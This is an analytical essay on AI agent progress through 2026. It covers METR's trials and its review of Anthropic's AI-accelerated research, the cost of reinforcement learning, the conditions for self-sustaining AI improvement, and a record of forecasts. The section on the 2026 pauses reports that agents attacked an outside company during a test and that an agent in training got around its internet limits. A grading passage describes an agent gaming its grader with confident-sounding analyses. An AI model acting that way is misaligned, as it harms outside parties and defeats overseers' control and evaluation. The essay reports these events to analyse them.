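Disappointing results can mean that agents aren't good enough or that people haven't learned to use them. METR's first trial mainly suggests that the agents weren't good enough. The programmers had the tools and some training, could ignore the AI, and showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The maintainers' rejections also show a weakness, but only in agents that work without feedback.

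Slow adoption explains more of what happened at the company that wanted to double its output. The order to double it changed little by itself. A programmer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, so the company didn't reach its target until the tenth month. Slow adoption can also keep average gains low across a whole profession. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' output by only 3.6%. That average includes people who barely use AI and people who use older tools, so it doesn't measure how much a current agent helps someone who relies on it.

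The later climb at the company could reflect practice or better models. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because use was rising so steadily that an invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as much effect as the real releases. Demirer and colleagues made a better comparison by looking only at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, so that everyone had the same amount of practice at any given date. The gain in commits levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same for months, saw no such rise. The timing suggests that better models were increasing output in real work, at least at the stage of writing code.

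The small rise in releases fits either explanation. Reviewers may be a bottleneck because agents still make mistakes that only people catch, in which case better agents would reduce the reviewers' work. Or companies may require checks that the code no longer needs. The company in He and colleagues' paper has in effect assumed the second explanation by letting software approve much of its code. Reversals would show that this assumption was wrong only if the defects surfaced quickly, and code that is merely hard to maintain can take years to become expensive.

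## What could speed agents up or slow them down in the next few months?

Better models have clearly raised programmers' output, so agents' progress in the next few months depends largely on what makes models better. Since 2024, models have improved mostly through reinforcement learning and larger training runs, and AI now does part of the work of developing new models.

Some of the next gains probably exist already. When METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it saw test scores for three unreleased models. The models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast on AI risk, describes all three as better than anything the public had seen. Anthropic may since have released some of them as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But developers finish models well before they sell them,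 so a shortage of chips or ideas that began today would have little effect on the agents people can use by spring.

### What reinforcement learning costs

In October 2025 Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the half-life model, argued that reinforcement learning had produced large gains for little compute, but that this was nearly over. He used OpenAI's published charts of its early reasoning models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils. In one chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Letting a model use 100 times as much compute while it answers typically raises such a score from 20% to 80%. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to produce the same gain.

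These poor returns hardly mattered while this kind of training was a tiny part of the total cost. Suppose it starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining and each tenfold increase adds about 15 points to the score, roughly as in OpenAI's charts.

| Cost of reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training cost (pretraining = 1) | Rise in total cost for the next 15 points |
|---|---|---|
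| 1% | 1.01 | 9% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 82% |
| 100% | 2 | 450% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 818% |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought its main competitors were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 would be the last cheap one. After that, progress would depend on how fast budgets grow. If a company quadruples its computing power for training every year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months.

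A related argument from early 2026 was that growth in METR's time horizons could slow. They had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. If the faster pace came from scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, the slower pace should return in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes a large share of spending. Agents would keep the gains they had already made. Two years at the faster pace would leave their horizons about ten times as long as two years at the slower one.

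One reply is that exam points are the wrong unit, because errors compound over a long job and extra training may be worth buying even when it barely raises a score. Ord's estimate also assumes that training methods stay as they are. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 in pretraining fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Nobody has shown publicly that reinforcement learning is becoming more efficient at the same rate, but if it did, the tenfold increase that takes 20 months would take 12.

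Scores from 2026 don't show the slowdown yet. The public Epoch index was still rising at its usual pace in September. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If reinforcement learning had brought only a quick gain, we would expect the jump but not the faster trend. However, Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate precisely because several other curves also fitted the data well.

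Pretraining has also picked up again. Ord's conclusion relied partly on its having stalled, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in the spring of 2026, predicted that companies would use much more computing power for training that year, probably mostly in pretraining, and get large returns. Anthropic's Claude Mythos did come from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, as Ord himself now stresses.

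This makes it hard to say whether he was right about reinforcement learning. It may have become as expensive as he expected while larger models hid the effect. If so, the effect would become visible over a year or two, when budgets can no longer cover both reinforcement learning and larger models, and probably not by the spring.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI research can also speed up because AI does some of it, but outsiders have had very little evidence of how much it does. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, found that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research is automated or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas.

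At Anthropic's invitation, METR took a closer look from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes the scores of unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training, headcount, spending on agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members, and published its report on 5 November.

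Its main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

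This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi, who accepts it, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

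Ord favors explaining the scores as a one-off jump, which big training runs usually bring. He calculates that, allowing for such a jump at Mythos, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its case that Anthropic let it publish. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other selections of benchmarks and models, and almost every version showed progress about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's next few models should help settle the question, because after a one-off jump scores would go back to climbing at the old rate.

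The public index, which follows the best model from any company, shows no such acceleration, and that is also odd. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. If it was catching up, its pace should drop once it has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli went through the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to 80,000 Hours, was convinced by it.

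#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the company would still be moving at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI would account for about 38% of its total current progress.

METR is confident that the computing power used to train models did not start growing faster, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. That makes sense, because an agent that became useful in October 2025 could not have done much for models that were nearly finished by then. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours argues that none of them explains why it lasted.

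Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls, those who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers very little weight, and its own trial is a good reason for caution, because programmers in it felt faster while AI slowed them down. Even if the figure were accurate, the company would not move 12 times as fast, just as a software firm that writes twice as much code does not put out twice as many releases.

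In the interviews, staff described AI as helping them more than replacing them. One researcher said people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

#### What Anthropic took out

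METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing parts include estimates of the speedup in training, the split of progress between computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

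As a result, no outsider can reconstruct the 80%. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for such work, but it depends on them for access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreement within METR's team.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But it also had a reason to report a low figure, because it had promised stronger security once AI helped it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the speedup below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the company told investors in early November that it might "imminently" reach that threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that the company said in a later filing that it had. This statement is somewhat better evidence than a boast because it brings the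 company new obligations.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Faster research could affect agents sooner than any other driver. A researcher who runs twice as many experiments this month can improve a model that comes out next quarter, and METR couldn't rule out a much faster pace within six months.

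### Faster progress at a higher price

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case made by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but argue that returns to research spending are diminishing, so each unit of progress has been more expensive than the last. They also conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

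Suppose a company spends $1 billion in one year and gains 10 points on an index, then spends $6 billion the next year and gains 20. Its annual gain has doubled, but the cost per point has risen from $100 million to $300 million. Progress can therefore speed up even as research gets harder, and the rising cost per point suggests that the pace will drop when spending stops growing.

Training compute alone can't explain what METR found, because its growth did not speed up, and steady growth should have produced steady progress. But companies also pay for experiments, staff and agents, and that spending may be part of the explanation. Hyperdimensional quotes sceptics, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

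The two explanations overlap more than the debate suggests. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on running its own agents and its research speeds up as a result, METR counts the gain as AI's contribution, while an economist counts the agents as another input to pay for. They still disagree about what happens when that spending stops rising.

Revenue has so far helped pay for this spending. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the first months of 2026. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson claims that revenue has since plateaued far below what could justify the spending, and raises the possibility of a market crash followed by deep cuts. A plateau would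 be an abrupt change from Todd's figures, which stop in the spring.

Rising costs normally take years to slow progress, as investors lose patience. A market crash could cut research budgets within months, but companies would still have the models they have already trained.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

If AI improves AI research, which improves AI, the process might in principle speed up without any more money, chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Two of the nine authors work at METR. In their baseline model it happens when

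a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms directly speeds up the discovery of further improvements. It is usually well below 1, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. To account for help from AI, c measures how much an improvement in algorithms raises a model's capabilities, and b measures how much those capabilities speed up research.

With invented values of 0.3 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c, the sum a + bc is 0.7, and progress gradually slows unless something else grows. If agents become twice as helpful to researchers, b rises to 1.6 and the sum to 1.1, so each improvement makes the next one come faster.

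Applied to real data, the condition requires each extra point on the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since the first coding agents. In effect, each point makes the next one 15% harder to get, and the 9% productivity gain offsets only part of that. If the number of people and chips stayed fixed, each point would take about 5.5% longer than the one before, so the eleventh point would take about 70% longer than the first.

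So the loop was probably not sustaining itself in September 2026, when the estimate was published. But the estimate is rough, and there are signs that the 9% has been rising. Even with the sum below 1, models can improve quickly, as they have so far, as long as companies keep adding chips, money and staff.

In October, Tadepalli (2026) reached a less settled answer in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model separates two ways AI can speed up research: by learning to do more of the tasks, or by doing the same tasks with less computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration needs enough of both. If agents can't choose experiments, people still have to, however little computing power the agents use. If capable agents need too much computing power, they can't do much research. He found that AI is probably learning new tasks fast enough, but that efficiency is borderline,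 and the acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. AI companies hold most of the information that would narrow this estimate and haven't made it public.

A shortage of computing power for experiments might also break the loop. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the fact that research needs both thinking and computation. Suppose agents design 1,000 experiments overnight and the company has chips to run only 50. Designing 2,000 would help only if the best 50 were better, and that takes judgement that agents have so far lacked. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, is more optimistic. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI has recently excelled, because much of the research rewards persistence. METR's speedrun supports him only in part, because agents made real gains but mostly by adjusting settings.

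*Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) made the sceptical case at the end of September. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam's reasons included diminishing returns and the absence of any visible acceleration in AI progress. Six weeks later, METR's report left the first reason unaffected but weakened the second, at least for one company.

### Chips, power and the cost of running agents

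Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit computing power. That could also slow progress in algorithms, which has historically accompanied growth in computation and may depend on it. But companies plan data centres and power supplies years ahead, so a shortage would first delay projects meant for later. METR's finding that Anthropic faced no such limit for 12 months is consistent with this, though it covers only one company and rests on a partly redacted analysis.

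The cost of running agents matters much sooner. Ord stressed that most of the early gains from reasoning came from letting models think for longer, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. Training is a one-off expense, but a company pays for longer thinking every time it uses the model. An agent that solves a problem for $3,000 may top a benchmark and still not be worth using at a firm whose engineer would solve it for $500.

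This can open a gap between what AI companies do with agents and what their customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that the companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their own AI as ordinary users can. Even if his figure is off, the companies surely use more, so some gains will appear inside them first.

Prices have been falling fast enough to close part of the gap. A price cut as large as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra can make a class of jobs worth giving to agents even if the agents are no more capable, and it takes effect on the day of release.

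### Work that nobody can grade quickly

Developers have no quick way to grade a model's attempts at much of the work people do. Hanson suspects this is why AI has gained so much in mathematics and coding and so little elsewhere. He says some people hope to extend the method with simulations of the physical world, but he sees only limited gains there so far.

Agents are already much better at work that is easy to check than at work that isn't. In March, Redwood Research estimated that agents could succeed half the time on easily checked programming tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The wide range reflects the uncertainty of the estimate, which assumes that the agent could spend about as much as the person would cost. But METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them.

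Developers can use a language model to grade an agent's work. This works well when the standard is easy to state, such as whether a summary mentions all five findings of a report, but badly when the grader misses the same errors as the model it is grading. For example, an agent that writes market analyses might learn that the grader gives higher scores to confident conclusions and long lists of evidence. Its scores would then rise while its clients lost money, and developers wouldn't find out until they saw how the market moved.

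Slow feedback is itself a serious obstacle. A coding agent can attempt a repair thousands of times in a day, but it may take a year to find out whether a model planned a factory well or chose a good research topic. Better graders could bring progress within months on work like customer support, where the outcome is known in days. For work whose results take years, fast training would require models to carry over skills from tasks that can be graded. Cunningham and colleagues allow that this may not happen. In their model, AI could get rapidly better at optimising AI while its broader abilities, on which most of the economic value depends, lag behind.

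Test scores could also understate progress. METR pointed out that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even while models were solving famous open problems. METR's index may therefore miss some gains at the top of the scale, just as it misses some failures in messier work.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose, as some did in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold after its agents attacked an outside company during a test in July. It restarted that run on 28 August, so both pauses are over.

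In September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause on evaluation and tool use must have ended at least in part, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra for office work in November. Some training runs may still be paused, since OpenAI could have trained that model before the pause.

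Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer. It still finished one training run in August or September and another in September or October, judging by dates in The Indian Express.

Pauses this short barely show up in the data. The Epoch index rises 14 points a year, so two weeks without progress would hold it back by about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A six-month halt would hold it back by seven points, which everybody would notice, and customers would feel the effect as soon as developers had released the models they had already finished.

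A longer slowdown would probably require companies to act together, because any company that stops alone falls behind the others. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice their old pace in October.

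## How good are short-range forecasts of agent progress, and what do they say now?

Forecasters have had a mixed record since early 2025. They overestimated exam scores and underestimated agents' progress on long tasks, and few made predictions about usefulness that were precise enough to check.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2025

In early 2025, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter predicted that progress was about to speed up. Companies had trained nothing much larger than GPT-4 for two years, and the next models would use at least ten times as much computing power. If, every five months, better methods double what a given amount of computing power can do, then a tenfold increase in computing power equals about 17 months of better methods. Adding the progress in methods over the roughly ten months left in the year gives about 27 months of progress in ten.

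The essay was right about the direction. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. But Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, while the essay had based its prediction mainly on larger training runs. On Epoch's index, the faster growth began in April 2024, almost a year before the essay predicted it.

The essay's benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high. Its median forecasts were 90% for SWE-bench Verified and about 75% for FrontierMath. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. In December, OpenAI reported about 40% for GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier. Faulty questions may have capped scores at about 84% on SWE-bench Verified and, at worst, 58% on FrontierMath, which would explain part of both misses.

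The revenue forecast was closer. The essay predicted that OpenAI would take in about $4.5 billion in the last quarter, an annual rate of $18 billion, and the company's finance chief later said annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025.

The essay was more pessimistic about agents, predicting that they would be "rather unimpressive" at the end of the year, able to book a restaurant table through a website but not to fix a nontrivial fault on a user's computer. It also predicted that AI would still be unable to write a compiler for a language as complex as Rust, and that another two years of progress would probably not make it coherent over long contexts. But METR's 50% horizon for the best model rose from one hour to more than five between February and November 2025, and agents have since written a compiler, though that kind of job suits them unusually well. The two years end in early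 2027, but the forecast already looks too pessimistic for programming that a computer can check. It may still hold for work that needs judgement.

### Forecasts of longer tasks

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had been doubling every seven months. In April the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted a faster curve. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, by a blogger who worked on that forecast, notes that OpenAI's next models matched the faster curve a few days later. METR's later measurements also supported the prediction.

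A reader of Redwood Research's blog wrongly predicted in 2025 that progress would plateau by the end of the year without another breakthrough in architecture. The reader reasonably asked what was driving METR's trend, and argued that it came from several separate boosts, such as reasoning and larger-scale reinforcement learning, most of which were levelling off. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in November, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled it in February.

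METR's own staff underestimated how fast the 50% horizon would grow. Late in 2025, one of them informally polled about a dozen colleagues on where it would be at the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported something comparable. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32, which implies a median of about 22 hours. Some readers thought this forecast was far above the trend, since a recent OpenAI model had a horizon of only 2 hours 42 minutes.

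*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update puts models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, well past both thresholds. METR has changed its tasks since the poll, but in May Mythos Preview had already reached about 16 hours on the old tasks.

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. One reason was that agents seemed unlikely to complete one-month tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That would have required their horizon to double every 96 days, a path Redwood gave only a one-in-four chance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Reaching one month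 (taken as 167 working hours) from there by the start of 2028 requires a doubling only every 118 days, so agents have been ahead of that path.

*METR Time Horizons* forecast that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, a period that has only partly passed. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's latest update, about the same as when the forecast appeared, so the trend has not clearly slowed.

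### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose agents take over its programming and then its research. In the scenario, this leads to an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with actual events and estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast.

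The group considered the part about early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. It considered the part about mid-2026 more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects or made acquiring chips a national priority. The biggest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, as measured by one survey.

The figure of 70% to 90% is a rough summary, because these forecasters graded their own predictions and the set of measures had changed. They dropped some expired predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look slower.

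Naam judges the scenario more harshly. In the scenario, agents can by now complete software tasks that take people months. He calculates that this overstates the length of real research tasks they can handle by a factor of more than 100, though he acknowledges that the forecasters used METR's kind of task and expected a gap between those tasks and real work.

The group's later forecasts have moved in both directions. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) relayed a report in The Guardian that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.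 FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the original timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected, and it is too early to tell whether it was right.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Exam scores at the end of 2025 were lower than Epoch's essay had predicted, and the Planned Obsolescence forecasts for that year were also too high. But AI did better on long tasks than METR's staff expected. This may be because percentage scores have a ceiling, while time horizons can keep growing and forecasters tend to assume they will follow an older, slower trend.

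In 2026 the best-documented forecasting errors were mostly underestimates. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR's estimate implies about 1.7, but much of the evidence is secret, so it isn't a firm test of his forecast. Many of these forecasters also know each other and read each other's work, and Mother Jones describes their community as a small world. Their similar mistakes are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than the same mistakes by independent forecasters would be.

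Forecasts of usefulness were much harder to check, though not consistently worse. Planned Obsolescence greatly underestimated AI revenue, and Epoch's essay slightly underestimated OpenAI's. Programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Epoch's essay also predicted that most of AI's economic value would come from mundane skills, such as adapting a plan and fixing mistakes. It gave no figure that would test this, and companies don't report revenue by skill.

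A forecast due this month has a similar problem. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. METR's latest result of about a week doesn't refute the forecast, because METR's tasks are not limited to that kind.

### Six months from METR's newest horizon

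The simplest forecast multiplies today's horizon by 2^(m/d), where m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. Over six months, doubling times of 3.6, 4.2 and 7 months multiply the horizon by 3.2, 2.7 and 1.8. METR's newest usable horizon figure is about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The table covers March 2027, six months after that release, and also June 2027, because the release is already three months old.

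| Doubling time | 50% horizon in March 2027 | 50% horizon in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate | 127 hours | 226 hours |
| 4.2 months, close to METR's earlier chart | 108 hours | 177 hours |
| 7 months, METR's original long-run trend | 72 hours | 98 hours |

By March the best agents would have a 50% success rate on tasks that take people roughly two to three working weeks. Over such a short period, the starting point matters more than the doubling time. The fastest growth rate gives a March forecast only 1.8 times that of the slowest, while METR's error bars have often spanned a factor of two in each direction. If Astra's true horizon is 20 hours, even the fastest growth gives only 63 hours in March, whereas the slowest growth gives 145 hours if the true horizon is 80.

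#### What would have to hold for real work?

OpenAI's figures allow a similar calculation for research jobs. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents working without help in October completed 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs and 35% of four-to-eight-hour jobs. If the curve relating job length to success rate keeps its October shape, and the job length at each success rate grows at METR's pace, the success rates in April 2027 would be as follows.

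| Doubling time | Two-to-four-hour jobs | Four-to-eight-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 65% | 54% |
| 4.2 months | 62% | 51% |
| 7 months | 56% | 44% |

This would be a large improvement, but agents would still fail at about half of the longer jobs. The forecast assumes that researchers will keep delegating similar work and that better models will fix the causes of failure. Better models may not fix failures caused by unclear requests or missing permissions.

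People also have to be able to check the work agents do on longer tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time saves an engineer time only if checking its work takes less than half as long as doing the job. Tripling the length of the tasks agents can do helps much less if checking their work also takes three times as long.

### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project published a new forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They roughly mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a similar milestone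 a 23% chance by the same date, according to a reader's comment on the project's blog.

The change comes mainly from METR's report, which the group interprets as showing that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of this by November. The group now considers the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. That doesn't replace August's grade of 70% to 90%, which covered several measures.

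They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent growth in models' research taste, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated, and mid-2028 from staff reports of how much AI helps them. When they ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median was February 2027.

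The February date is the least trustworthy. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of futures pass the test, and most of those assume that AI already has the research taste of a median researcher. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful, which makes that assumption hard to accept. The date also moves later if the model has to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May. The group describes its analysis of why the old model failed as highly preliminary.

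The other methods overlap because several depend on Anthropic's scores or its staff's estimates. Infobae also reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace less exceptional than it looks by comparison. METR also says the index could underestimate future progress if AI automates more of the research.

The group's August method gives very different dates for an automated coder depending on how much AI already speeds up programmers. It assumes that the extra speed from AI, beyond what programmers could do alone, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians were a twofold speedup in August, a doubling of the extra speed every five months, and a 20-fold speedup when an automated coder arrives. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. If programmers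 were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date is September 2027. If they were only 1.04 times as fast, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhat less confident than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless progress slows, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report because they had ignored earlier signs, and he warns that small differences in acceleration can shift such dates a lot.

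Some other warnings are more urgent. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" is a caveat, and she also called for much more and better evidence.

Naam remains the most direct sceptic. He accepts that exponential growth could close a hundredfold gap between benchmarks and real work in about seven doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling and four years at seven months. But he thinks agents are improving at real work more slowly than either trend implies. In February 2026, before the autumn's evidence, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI automates 99% of AI research around 2032. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's forecast of "powerful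 AI" by early 2027, now only months away, is unlikely to come true, and criticises the company for giving no intermediate predictions.

### What to look for in the first half of 2027

The thresholds below come mostly from the calculations above. Results between the two columns would not clearly favour either side.

| Measure | Latest value | Would favour rapid gains | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
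| METR's 50% horizon, by June | about 40 hours | over 220 hours | under 80 hours |
| Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour jobs, by April | 35% | 50% or more | 40% or less |
| Success at writing code for OpenAI's systems that run finished models, by April | 25% | 40% or more | 30% or less |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | none | at least one in ten | still none |
| Best score on the public Epoch index, by June | 167 in September | over 183 | under 172 |
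| Extra software releases by the heaviest users of AI tools | 30% | 50% or more | still about 30% |

The thresholds for METR's horizon are far apart because its measurement errors are large. If 40 hours was the right starting point, a measured horizon of 220 hours would be hard to explain with a seven-month doubling time, even if it were twice the true value. The best score on the Epoch index would reach about 177 by June at the usual growth of 14 points a year, and 188 at twice that pace. The thresholds for useful evaluations and software releases are more arbitrary, but those two measures are the hardest to raise by training models on more tests.

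Anthropic's position on the public index would also help. Zvi's *AI #195* reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable there. If Anthropic keeps improving at twice its old pace and its competitors do not speed up, its next models should pull clearly ahead. If its next models only stay level with competitors' models, either the competitors have sped up too or Anthropic was mostly catching up.

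A disagreement between the measures would help most in judging Naam's argument. If METR's horizon passed 220 hours while OpenAI's agents still completed about 35% of the four-to-eight-hour jobs, the gap he describes would be widening. The comparison would be fair only if OpenAI gave new agents a fixed sample of October's jobs.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies halted large training runs for several months, flat results in the spring would not show that its forecasts of what was technically possible had been wrong.
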